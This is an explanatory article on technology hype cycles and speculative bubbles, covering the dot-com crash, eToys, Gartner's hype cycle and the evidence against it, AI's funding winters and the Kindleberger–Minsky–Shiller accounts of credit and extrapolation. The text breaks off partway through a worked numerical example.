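# Technology hype cycles and bubbles: how they form, how they deflate, and whether they can be forecast

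## What a technology bubble is: definitions and the dot-com example

In a technology bubble, investors bid up the shares of companies that work with a new technology until they cost more than the companies can ever earn for their owners, and the shares later collapse. Historians and economists have used the term for British railways in the 1840s, American radio in the 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. The technology itself often does well, as radio did when it became an ordinary household object. *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's history of 58 major innovations, gives the example of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio manufacturer and broadcaster of its day. RCA's share price rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Even adjusted for dividends, it did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when the company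 made most of its money from television.

### Attention, investment and share prices

Attention, investment and share prices all rise in such an episode, but they can rise and fall at different times. Attention is how much the press and the public talk about the technology. It becomes hype when public expectations exceed what the technology can do so far. Investment is the money people spend on building, for example to found companies, hire engineers or lay cable. Share prices are what investors pay one another for stakes in existing companies.

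Investment is distinct from share prices, though newcomers easily confuse the two. Someone who buys a share on a stock exchange pays its previous owner, not the company. But a high share price lets a company sell new shares on good terms and spend the proceeds, so investment tends to rise after prices do, and companies that depend on outside money are in trouble when prices fall. Use of the technology can keep growing even while attention, investment and prices all shrink.

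### Fundamental value

The fundamental value of an asset is the sum of all the income it will pay its owners, with each payment discounted to today because money due later is worth less than money in hand. Someone who can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere would pay $100 now for a sure $110 in a year, but only about $39 for a sure $100 in ten years, because $39 grows to roughly $100 over a decade at 10 percent. At that rate, a mature company that pays its owners $10 a year forever is worth $100, and about $61 of that comes from the first ten years.

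For a young company the sum looks very different. Suppose one earns $1 million this year and puts every dollar back into the business for ten years. After that it settles down, and investors value it as they value many established companies, at 20 times its yearly earnings (a price-earnings ratio of 20). Its worth today then depends on how fast its earnings grow in the meantime:

| Yearly growth in earnings | Earnings in year ten | Value in year ten | Value today, discounted at 10% |
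|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $4.0 million | $81 million | $31 million |
| 20% | $6.2 million | $124 million | $48 million |
| 25% | $9.3 million | $186 million | $72 million |
| 30% | $13.8 million | $276 million | $106 million |

When all of a company's value lies at least ten years away, an investor who expects it to grow 25 percent a year should pay 50 percent more for it than one who expects 20 percent. Nobody has any evidence about a period that far ahead. If investors first expect 30 percent and then learn enough to expect 20, the price falls by 55 percent, even if 30 percent was a reasonable guess at the time.

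The same arithmetic also runs backwards, from a price to the growth that would justify it. Ofek and Richardson, in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, did this for 400 internet companies as of February 2000. All were pure plays, companies whose fortunes depend almost wholly on one technology. Their formula is

P/E today = [(1 + g) / (1 + r)]^T × P/E later

where P/E is the price-earnings ratio, g the yearly growth in earnings, r the yearly return that investors require and T the number of years of fast growth. The companies as a group were losing money, so they had no meaningful ratio. Ofek and Richardson therefore made a generous assumption: that each part of the sector already earned the profit margins of its conventional counterpart. The 50 online retailers, for instance, had revenues of about $4.5 billion. At an ordinary retailer's margin of 1.9 percent that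 would have meant earnings of $85 million, and the stock market valued the group at 856 times that amount.

The ratio for the whole sector was 605. To bring it down to 20 over ten years, earnings would have had to grow 40.6 percent a year if investors required no return, and 63.1 percent a year if they required 16 percent. Between 1951 and 1998, only about one company in fifty sustained earnings growth above 31.3 percent a year for a decade, and the entire sector would have had to exceed that rate. Ofek and Richardson call this a "strong, circumstantial case" against rational pricing. The case is circumstantial because nobody can observe what buyers expected, and some economists still defend the prices as a reasonable response to great uncertainty.

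### Boom and bust, bubble, crash

A boom and bust is a large rise in prices followed by a large fall, whatever the cause. A bubble is a boom in which prices exceed fundamental value. Anyone with a price chart can identify a boom and bust, but calling it a bubble also makes a claim about what buyers could reasonably have believed when they bought.

Goldfarb and Kirsch use a Christmas tree to distinguish foolish buyers from those who make a reasonable mistake. A person who pays full price for a tree on 26 December, planning to resell it, is a fool. The people who bought RCA shares in 1929 are harder to judge. They may have been foolish, or they may have made a sensible estimate of the company's future profits that turned out too high. The price collapse and the losses would be the same in either case. Comparing the 1929 price with the profits RCA later earned doesn't settle the question either,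 because the accuracy of an estimate doesn't show whether the buyer had good reasons for it.

The choice of word matters for policy. Governments may have a reason to try to prevent the next boom if folly drove this one, but if reasonable bets failed, the losses are part of how an economy finds out which ventures work. Goldfarb and Kirsch look for folly indirectly. They call a boom and bust a bubble if many inexperienced investors entered the market, drawn by an identifiable story about the technology. This test is workable, but it can mistake a sound investment boom for folly because inexperienced investors are sometimes right.

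According to Quinn and Turner, in *The Bubble Triangle*, writers such as Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift began applying the word "bubble" to financial markets in 1719, to describe new companies that they thought both worthless and deceptive. Quinn and Turner prefer the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's looser definition, a steep rise in price followed by a steep fall, because it leaves the causes open for investigation. They accept that, under this definition, nobody can identify a bubble with certainty until it has burst. Shiller (2005), in *Irrational Exuberance*, includes a cause in the definition, in which news of rising prices spreads enthusiasm from person to person and the enthusiasm brings in more buyers. The finance economist Eugene Fama rejects the word because, he argues, no one has ever formally defined it.

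Researchers who count bubbles need a rule they can apply to old price records. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, point out that a test against fundamental value requires a model of that value, and they work from prices alone. For single industries, they count a doubling within 12 months as a boom, a fall by half as a crash, and a boom followed by a crash within the next 12 months as a bubble. Other researchers choose other figures, so the terms "run-up" (a steep rise) and "crash" mean little unless the size and period of the price change are specified.

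### The dot-com boom and bust

The dot-com boom is usually dated from 9 August 1995, when Netscape held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Netscape's web browser had more than 70 percent of the market, but the company had yet to make a profit. The 1995 Blog (2020) recounts that the shares went on sale at $28, but buyers so outnumbered sellers that trading could not begin for nearly two hours. The first trade was at $71, and the shares closed at $58.25. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where Netscape and many other young technology companies listed, closed that day at 1,005.

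On 10 March 2000 the Nasdaq composite reached an intraday high of 5,132, a rise of about 410 percent. (Goldfarb and Kirsch print "more than 500%", but a fivefold increase is a gain of 400 percent.) The record close was 5,048, according to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. By 23 September 2002 the index had fallen to 1,185, about 77 percent below its peak, and it reached its lowest close, 1,114, on 9 October.

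The Nasdaq fell in stages. Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* (2015) describes a slow decline after the peak, then a loss of a third in ten sessions, including 9.67 percent on 14 April 2000. Prices recovered somewhat after May, and many investors thought the worst was over, but heavy selling resumed in the autumn.

Shares in older and more varied companies fell much less. From the Nasdaq's peak to its low, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 27 percent and the broader S&P 500 lost 44 percent, according to Associated Press' *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013). If a crash is defined as a fall by half within three years, only the Nasdaq crashed of the three indexes. Goldfarb and Kirsch give the Dow's loss as 54 percent, but the index levels they quote are from the financial crisis of 2007–09. The correct figure better supports their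 point that the damage was concentrated in technology. An index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000 and lost 80 percent in the next nine months.

Investment surged late in the boom. WilmerHale's *Internet IPOs Conclude a Sensational Year in 1999* counts 42 internet companies that raised $1.96 billion through initial public offerings (IPOs) in 1998, and 289 that raised $24.66 billion in 1999. The economist Jay Ritter's list *IPOs doubling on the first day* has 117 entries for 1999, compared with 39 for the previous 24 years combined. It has 77 for 2000, but only one from the last quarter, almost two years before the Nasdaq reached its low. Shiller blames the boom for overinvestment by companies generally, which ended in a collapse of investment spending and a worldwide recession.

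The online toy shop eToys was losing money while its share price rose. "We're losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand," its chief executive, Toby Lenk, said. The plan, which investors knew as "get big fast", was to win customers at a loss, let volume bring costs down, and collect the profits later. The company sold its first shares at $20 on 20 May 1999, and they traded as high as $85 by that afternoon, according to CNNfn's *eToys plays well on Street* (1999). The company history *eToys Inc* puts its closing market value that day at $7.8 billion, against $5.6 billion for Toys "R" Us, then the giant of the toy trade.

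eToys had taken in $30 million in its latest financial year and lost $28.6 million. Toys "R" Us took in about $30 million a day. The giant was hardly in perfect health: Toys "R" Us' *Annual Report 2002* lists a loss of $132 million for the year to January 1999, then a profit of $279 million for the year after (Goldfarb and Kirsch give $376 million).

eToys shares reached their high of $86 on 11 October 1999, according to a Bloomberg data page that the digital-art organisation Rhizome has preserved. Goldfarb and Kirsch place that price in February 2000, but the shares had sunk by then. On 27 January 2000 they dropped 21 percent in a day to just under $17, below their offer price. Masterson (2000), in *Internet toy story*, covered the results that eToys published the same day: quarterly sales had grown fivefold and customer accounts had tripled, while the loss had widened from $8.2 million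 to $62.5 million. So a leading dot-com had lost four-fifths of its value some six weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, in the middle of its best year for sales. Over the 12 months to March 2000 its revenue rose from $30 million to $151 million, by the figures in E-Commerce Times' *eToys at the Crossroads*.

That kind of growth needed new money from investors, who stopped supplying it. The next Christmas season was disappointing, and ABC News' *The Rise and Fall of eToys* cites an analyst who said the company didn't have the cash to survive a setback. eToys closed in March 2001, with its shares at nine cents.

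More people used the internet every year, but the Nasdaq did not set a new record until 23 April 2015, or until January 2018 after adjusting for inflation. Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses internet bubble peak to set new record* (2015) reported that the four largest companies in the index were by then Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Investors could not have bought shares in two of them at the March 2000 peak, because Google was still private and Facebook did not exist. Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the failure of Toys "R" Us in 2018 to general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon, not to specialist online shops like eToys.

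### Three forecasts and five explanations

It takes different skills to forecast whether a boom will end in a crash, when the crash will come, and what will be left afterwards. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and anyone who took the phrase as a signal to sell was more than three years early. The backers of eToys were right that shoppers would buy toys online, but they lost their money because they chose the wrong retailer.

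How well bubbles can be forecast depends on why booms and busts happen, and there are five main views. Analysts at the consultancy Gartner hold that expectations of new technologies follow one standard curve, rising from a trigger to a peak, falling into a trough, and then climbing a slope to a plateau of everyday use. Kindleberger, Shiller and their followers point to easy credit, imitation and extrapolation (expecting recent price gains to continue). Some finance economists reply that investors can price a new technology sensibly, given how little they know, and still take heavy losses as they learn more. Carlota Perez and William Janeway argue that speculation pays for useful networks and inventions that cautious investors would never fund. Some econometricians and physicists are the most optimistic about forecasting, because they believe a distinctive acceleration in prices reveals a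 bubble before it bursts.

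## The view that hype follows one standard curve

Gartner sells research and advice to companies that buy information technology, and it uses the hype cycle to show them how far each new technology has come. The curve tracks expectations, but Gartner has also drawn conclusions about investment from it. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a guide for the firm's clients, Linden and Fenn (2003) suggest that venture capitalists buy into young companies while hype is rising and consider selling at the peak, before a "microbubble" bursts. If every technology followed the curve, forecasters would know that disappointment would follow excitement and that useful products would follow disappointment, and they would only have to work out the dates.

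### From a magazine article to Gartner's chart

The idea of a standard hype curve is older than Gartner's version. Howard Fosdick, a consultant, wrote *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (1992) for managers of corporate computing departments who had to guess which new products would last. He drew two lines over time, one for how useful a technology is to such departments and one for its publicity. He proposed to gauge publicity from the number of trade-press articles and conferences about the technology and from how often vendors borrow its vocabulary in their advertisements. In his account, publicity peaks before most companies can use the technology and dies down as the technology becomes useful.

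One of Fosdick's examples was DB2, a database program for IBM mainframes. IBM announced it in 1983 and released it in 1985, but companies had no usable version until 1987. By 1990 it dominated its market. The press had covered it most between 1983 and 1985, and by 1992, when 6,000 computing departments ran their daily business on it, conference speakers had moved on to newer topics. Fosdick attributed this pattern to self-interest. Trade papers need headlines, vendors need to look up to date, and industry analysts (he was one himself) earn more from a flashy talk on trends than from a solid one about DB2.

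Fosdick admitted that he could not verify his figure with numbers. He also drew the usefulness line only for technologies that succeed, so the figure does not show how many technologies succeed.

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, published the first hype cycle in 1995. Her colleague Mark Raskino said in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* that Fenn had noticed that press interest in a technology would rise and fall, and that the technology often disappeared, then started to come back a year or two later. Clients asked for an update in 1996, according to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005), and by 2005 Gartner was issuing 68 such charts covering more than 1,600 technologies and trends. Fosdick complains that Gartner often used his idea without crediting him, though Linden and Fenn credit him in one sentence with observing that hype precedes maturity.

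### Five stages from two curves

Linden and Fenn tie each stage to the state of the products and to the share of likely customers who have adopted them:

| Stage | Publicity | Products | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration gets attention | Laboratory prototypes | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Mass coverage, then the first bad press | Expensive first versions that need much adapting | Almost none |
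| Trough of disillusionment | A few cautionary tales | Suppliers merge or fail, and the rest improve their products | Under 5 percent |
| Slope of enlightenment | Companies learn where the technology works | Second and third versions | Rises towards 30 percent |
| Plateau of productivity | The benefits are no longer news | Ready to use on purchase | About 30 percent and growing fast |

Bluetooth was near the start of this path in 2002, when a wireless headset cost $200. Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to eventually cost about $5.

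The curve combines what Raskino described as a wave of social excitement, which rises and falls, and the slow spread of actual use. Its height is roughly the level of excitement plus the maturity of the technology, which grows slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off. A trough appears only if excitement collapses before maturity starts to rise quickly. If the technology matures early, the two merge into a single climb. If it never matures, the curve drops and stays down. The famous shape is therefore only one of several possible shapes. Which one appears depends on engineering and markets, and the level of excitement gives little information about either.

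The hype cycle also adds hype to technological maturity, although the two have no common unit. Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" in 2003 and later renamed it "expectations", which Raskino explained as people's belief in a technology's future value. Neither label fits the whole line. Linden and Fenn write that the first rise comes from media hype and the second from better performance and growing adoption, and that hype about a fully mature technology usually disappears. A count of newspaper articles about IBM's DB2 database would therefore show the peak and the fall, but not the second rise, which Gartner calls the "slope of enlightenment". *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a history of an earlier wave of AI, notes that researchers have only sketched how the hype and maturity curves interact, even though that interaction sets the height and pace of the cycle.

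### How Gartner places a technology and dates its arrival

Gartner's analysts agree among themselves where to place each technology on the curve. Raskino listed stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries among their evidence. Early on, they rely mainly on the amount of hype, but they give it less weight as information about performance and sales comes in. One technology can have several positions at once. In 2003, Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

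A technology's position on the curve doesn't show when it will reach the plateau. Gartner forecasts that separately as "years to plateau", using a symbol beside each technology for one of five categories: less than two years, two to five, five to ten, more than ten, or obsolete before reaching the plateau. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024), for instance, forecast that "composite AI", which combines several AI techniques in one system, would be standard within two years. Judging whether a technique has become "standard" is much harder than checking the date.

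Gartner's estimates of how long a technology takes to move through the curve have also changed. In 2003 Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one and one or two decades for a slow one. Raskino later gave 10 to 30 years. The explanation accompanying Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) gives three to five. A company that planned its purchases around the curve would plan very differently depending on which estimate it used.

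A deeper problem with using the charts as evidence is that the analysts start with the curve and then choose a point on it for each technology, so every technology on a Gartner chart follows the curve by construction. A technology that behaves oddly can only jump along the line or vanish from the chart, and both happen. *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (THE Journal, 2024) reports that the analysts moved cloud AI services backwards in 2024, from the slope to the trough. Any test of the curve has to use data from outside the charts or follow the same technologies through the charts over many years.

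### Why people promise too much

Fosdick's explanation, that many people profit from exaggeration, is plausible, but sociologists of technology have a stronger one. Harro van Lente developed it in the 1990s, and *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) surveys the field. The explanation starts from the fact that people have to act on promises before anyone can know whether the promises are true.

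A research group or company that wants money promises what its technology will do. Funders cannot test the claim, so they compare it with rivals' claims, and a modest proposal tends to lose. Once the money arrives, the promise becomes an obligation, with targets, deadlines and a budget that somebody has to defend. Other companies and governments then join in, partly because they fear being left behind, and their commitment makes the promise look more credible. If the engineers miss the deadline, everyone can see it, and supporters who joined late because of the promise have reason to leave.

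In this account, hype can arise without anyone being foolish. An engineer who gave an honest range of outcomes might never get the funds to find out which was right. Distance from the work adds to the hype, because ministers and managers hear the promise but not about the unsolved problems that people in the laboratory know. Sometimes the promise comes true because people believed it. Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip used the example of Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Each chip maker planned to keep that pace because it assumed that its rivals would.

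This is the best case for expecting disappointment to follow hype, since it explains why promises should repeatedly exceed results. But it supports only the first half of Gartner's curve. Missed obligations explain why support declines but not why the technology would recover, which depends on whether somebody can make it work at a price customers will pay.

### Hydrogen fuel cells

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity, and its only exhaust is water. In the late 1990s carmakers spoke of selling fuel-cell cars by 2004. In January 2003 President George W. Bush promised $1.2 billion for hydrogen research and said that a child born that year could have a fuel-cell car as a first car. The promise turned into obligations much as van Lente described. The US Department of Energy set a cost target of $30 per kilowatt for 2015 and expected industry to decide by the same year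 whether to begin commercial production. In 2009 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, tried to cut most of the funding for fuel-cell cars, but Congress restored much of it. Toyota began selling its Mirai in Japan in December 2014, a decade after the date carmakers had first given. By then, buyers of clean cars had largely turned to battery-powered models.

Ruef and Markard, in *What Happens After a Hype?* (2010), studied stationary fuel cells, which supply heat and power to buildings. They traced expectations through press coverage and compared them with the work of companies and researchers. Coverage peaked in the early 2000s, then fell as suppliers postponed their products, but development work declined much less. Ruef and Markard explain the difference by distinguishing narrow expectations, such as a particular heater being ready by a particular year, from broad ones, such as the belief that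 energy supply has to become cleaner. In their account, disappointment weakened the narrow expectations, while the broad ones survived and sustained the development programmes.

Bakker and Budde's *Technological Hype and Disappointment* (2012) also asks whether hype harms a technology in the end, using the case of hydrogen cars. The fuel-cell case suggests that the damage can be limited. Germany's national hydrogen programme and the European Union's joint undertaking with industry both began in the hopeful years and continued after the press lost interest. Fuel cells match the peak and fall of the curve well, but a forecaster who relied on the rest of it in 2004 would have expected hydrogen cars to be in ordinary use long ago.

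### AI's earlier peaks

Artificial intelligence has gone through the cycle several times. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised thinking machines within a generation. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government withdrew most of its support, and American military funders also cut back. People in the field call a period of reduced funding like this an AI winter.

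The next boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Fosdick recalls a series in *Fortune* magazine that promised they would transform business computing by 1990, and industry analysts who thought programmers would be obsolete within a decade. The market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed in 1987, and a second winter followed. According to Fosdick, companies did adopt expert systems widely, as one tool among many, once the programs ran on ordinary office machines and could exchange data with existing software in COBOL, the standard business language. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* describes a further wave, centred on web pages that machines could interpret and programs that would act on a user's behalf.

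In 2003, Linden and Fenn called AI a "phoenix" technology, one that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and listed it with biometrics and intelligent agents. The label fits AI's history fairly well, but it makes the curve less useful as a guide. Someone who reasoned in 1988 that AI was in the trough and would therefore recover would have been right, but only after more than twenty years. The recovery came mainly from neural networks, which learn from data, and hardly at all from the hand-written rules that investors had funded in the 1980s.

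Whether AI had one long cycle with many peaks or several short ones depends on what counts as the same technology. Similarly, Raskino noted that software that companies rented over the internet had a poor reputation as "application service provision" and came back under the name "software as a service". Anyone counting recoveries has to decide whether that was the same technology recovering or a new one succeeding after the old one failed.

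### Following the names through the charts

In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, looked for a review of Gartner's old charts, found none and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. He took the annual charts for emerging technologies, which began in 1995, and followed each technology from one year to the next. Of the more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared for a single year and never returned. Of those that Gartner tracked for longer, a fifth became obsolete before they had any mainstream success. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, came onto the chart early and then moved along the curve roughly as Gartner supposes.

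Gartner's predictions held up "not that well", according to Icon Ventures. Mullany thinks people believe in the curve because they remember the technologies that survived and remember their own predictions as better than they were. He concludes that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage quoted by David Gerard, a system administrator and cryptocurrency critic. Gerard adds the example of smartphones, which appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

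A technology that disappears from Gartner's chart after a single year has not necessarily failed. Gartner picks a few dozen technologies for the chart out of the many hundreds it follows, and it may drop one because it has become less interesting, split it up, or rename it.

The Economist built on this kind of work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) by checking what became of the technologies. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from breakthrough through excitement and disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without going through that cycle. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half enter the trough, because the four in ten that climb out make up a fifth of the total.

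These figures are rough, since someone had to judge whether each technology had peaked and whether it had recovered, but they agree quite well with Gartner's own experience. Raskino told The Irish Times that about 40 percent of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a more favourable analysis by Kaivo-Oja (2020) of 151 emerging technologies, most of which reportedly passed through all five stages before they won wide acceptance. That result is hard to reconcile with Raskino's figure, especially since Gartner's analysts have every reason to put the success rate high.

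A reasonable starting estimate, then, is that a technology in the trough will probably not recover. Gerard objects to blockchain promoters who argue the reverse. They treat the collapse of interest as a sign that recovery will follow, just when they have the least evidence that their product is useful.

### What academic researchers found

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which contained 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaics and a method of burning coal as gas), they also counted news articles to measure visibility and internet searches to measure public interest. After comparing the results with Gartner's procedure, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They proposed a mathematical model that would base a technology's position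 on measurements, so that two analysts with the same data would put it in the same place.

Steinert returned to the subject with Dedehayir in *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016). They looked for the cycle in Gartner's own records and found that the reports were inconsistent with one another. They recommend keeping the idea of hype, with its peaks and disappointments, and adding it to older models of how technologies spread. They are less committed to the fixed sequence of five stages.

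Other researchers have had some success finding the curve in single technologies. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) reports a curve of roughly the right shape in the research literature on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many screens. It also says that researchers had rarely managed to verify the cycle by experiment, and that its popularity with corporate clients seemed to be accepted in place of proof. Examples of hype rising and falling are easy to find, but nobody has shown that most technologies go on to complete the curve.

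### Gartner's defence

In its defense, Gartner never promised that every technology would succeed. Besides phoenixes, Linden and Fenn list "ghosts", which work but attract too few customers, technologies that rivals make extinct, and fast ones such as text messaging, which people adopt so easily that they skip the peak and the trough. Gartner's current explanation says that some innovations "fall off along the way". These exceptions are realistic, but allowing all of them makes the model compatible with almost any history. Despite listing these exceptions, Linden and Fenn still write of an "inevitable pattern of excitement and disillusionment".

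The firm also describes the curve as an educational tool. As such, its purpose is to stop managers from buying something because it is fashionable or ignoring it because it is out of fashion, and that advice is sound whether or not most technologies recover. Linden and Fenn tell clients to use other methods to rank technologies against one another. But Gartner has sometimes claimed more for the curve. Fenn and Raskino subtitled their 2008 book *How to Choose the Right Innovation at the Right Time*, and *A model for picking technology winners?* (Davidson, 2009) reviewed it for business strategists.

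In 1999, Gartner analyst Alexander Drobik used the hype cycle to predict that the dot-com bubble would end at the start of the new millennium, according to Packt Hub. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, so his timing was good. But this is a single forecast from a firm that has since placed thousands of technologies on the curve. A full score of Gartner's years-to-plateau estimates would be a much better basis for judging the method, and nobody has compiled one.

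### Generative AI on the curve

Gartner spotted generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, early but dropped it from its emerging-technologies chart in 2022, the year when it mattered most. The technology first appeared on the chart in 2020. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reports that it was still climbing from the trigger in 2021, but that the 2022 chart left it out and gave space to the metaverse and to NFTs, tradable certificates for digital items. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in 2023 generative AI was back on the chart, close to the peak.

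In a June 2024 report quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, Gartner wrote that generative AI "has passed the Peak of Inflated Expectations" and that most investment in it had yet to produce the expected business value. Gartner placed it in the trough on its 2025 AI chart. Fewer than 30 percent of the AI managers Gartner surveyed said that their chief executives were happy with the return on investment. Gartner's announcement of its next chart (Gartner, 2026) gives no position for generative AI, but reports that companies' worries have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

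ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold while Gartner moved generative AI from the peak to the trough. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Public attention also persisted. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) tracked Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025 and found a gradual, sustained rise, with spikes when companies released major models. AI share prices rose in both 2024 and 2025.

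According to the 2003 guide, a technology in the trough has reached less than 5 percent of its likely users, but eight hundred million people is nearly a tenth of the world's population. The picture is more mixed for Gartner's clients, which are organisations, because an employee can use a chatbot every day without the employer earning anything from it. In Gartner's October 2026 count, only 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, while more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Disappointment with returns and rapid growth in use were both real, but a chart that gives each technology a single point cannot show both. Gartner also forecast in its announcement that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, a prediction that will be easier to check than any position on the curve.

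## The view that bubbles come from easy credit, imitation and extrapolation

The economists Charles Kindleberger, Hyman Minsky and Robert Shiller put borrowing and trading, which Gartner's hype cycle leaves out, at the centre of their accounts of bubbles. In their view, people start buying for a good reason, such as a useful invention, and end up buying because the price has gone up or because they can borrow the money. Land and foreign loans have started this process too. Kindleberger wrote in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, first published in 1978, that such excesses and the crises that follow are "if not inevitable, at least historically common".

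### From displacement to panic

Kindleberger's chapter *Anatomy of a Typical Crisis* sets out the sequence, which he took largely from Minsky. It starts with a displacement, an outside event big enough to raise expected profits in at least one important part of the economy. In the United States in the 1920s, the displacement was the spread of cars, electricity and telephones, and in the 1990s it was cheap computing and communication. A war, a bumper harvest or looser banking rules can have the same effect.

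The next stage is a boom financed by credit. Lenders see few losses, so they accept smaller down payments and riskier customers, and established banks lend more freely because they don't want to lose business to newer ones. Rising prices make this lending look prudent. For example, an investor might own $100 of shares and owe $50. If the shares double, the investor has $200 of shares against the same debt, and a lender that accepts the original ratio of debt to shares will lend another $100 to buy more. The investor then owns $300 of shares and owes $150. If prices fall back to where they began, the shares are worth $150 and the investor has nothing left after the debt. Without the second loan, the investor would be no worse off than at the start.

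In the third stage, euphoria, people buy mainly to resell at a higher price, and others copy them. Kindleberger thought there was "nothing as disturbing to one's well-being and judgment" as seeing a friend get rich. Professional forecasts also became more hopeful in the late 1990s, when Wall Street analysts projected that American corporate profits would grow 15 percent a year for five years. That growth would have taken profits' share of national income 40 percent above its previous record.

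The sellers now include insiders, people who bought early and are taking their profits. The price keeps rising as long as newcomers are keener to buy than insiders are to sell. When that changes, an uneasy period follows in which some owners sell to raise cash, while others hold on because they expect a recovery. Then a bank failure, a fraud or a sharp fall in one price starts a panic, which Kindleberger compares to a crowd trying to get through a door before it slams. The panic ends when prices are low enough to tempt buyers, when the authorities halt trading, or when a central bank convinces investors that they will be able to get cash.

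### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

Minsky wanted to explain why good times make finance fragile. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe. Suppose three companies have each borrowed $100 at 10 percent and must repay $10 of it this year, so that each owes $20 in all:

| Type of finance | Income this year | What the company can pay |
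|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $30 | The interest and the repayment |
| Speculative | $12 | The interest, but it has to borrow again to make the repayment |
| Ponzi | $6 | Less than the interest, so it borrows more or sells assets |

Ponzi finance is named after Carlos Ponzi, whose scheme in Boston in the early 1920s relied on new deposits to pay interest on old ones.

Minsky argues that an economy of mostly hedge borrowers tends to absorb shocks, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers magnifies them. Long prosperity shifts an economy toward speculative and Ponzi borrowing. A rise in interest rates can then turn a company into a Ponzi borrower even if its business hasn't changed. In the example, if the rate rises to 15 percent, the company with an income of $12 can no longer pay its interest. Companies that are short of cash have to sell assets, and if many sell at once, prices collapse.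 In Minsky's theory this can start without an outside shock, whereas Kindleberger's sequence begins with one.

Debt explains some technology bubbles better than others. The online toy shop eToys depended on new money much as a Ponzi borrower does, but it raised much of it by selling shares, on which it owed no interest. When a company like that fails, shareholders bear most of the loss and banks can keep lending. The United States had a mild recession after the dot-com crash but a banking crisis after the housing crash of 2007–08. This difference fits Minsky's emphasis on debt, but it also means that easy bank credit can't fully explain the dot-com boom.

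### Prices and stories

Shiller's explanation does not depend on borrowing. When a price rises, people look for a reason and often decide that the economy has entered a new era. Journalists repeat the story because large gains make good news. The story attracts new buyers, who push the price up further, which seems to confirm the story. Shiller compares this to a naturally arising Ponzi scheme, in which early investors' gains come from later investors' money without anyone running the scheme or having to lie.

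A story can become popular because prices are rising, even if it is largely true. Alan Greenspan first worried about high share prices in 1996. About a year later, according to Kindleberger, he discovered a surge in American productivity, which made the same prices look more reasonable. Productivity did grow quickly in the late 1990s, so this case alone can't show whether rising share prices produced the productivity argument or only made people readier to accept it.

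### The arithmetic of extrapolation

Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, turn this feedback into equations. Some of their investors compare the price with fundamental value. The others mostly extrapolate from recent price gains. A simplified version needs only two lines:

price = fundamental value + 1.5 × S

new S = half of old S + half of the last price change

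S measures enthusiasm, as a running average of past price changes in which recent ones count most. Suppose the price has been steady at 100, so that S is zero, and good news about a technology then raises fundamental value to 110 for good:

| Period | Last price change | S | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 2 | +10 | 5 | 117.5 |
| 3 | +7.5 | 6.25 | 119.4 |
| 4 | +1.9 | 4.1 | 116.1 |
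| 5 | −3.3 | 0.4 | 110.6 |
| 6 | −5.5 | −2.6 | 106.2 |
| 7 | −4.4 | −3.5 | 104.8 |

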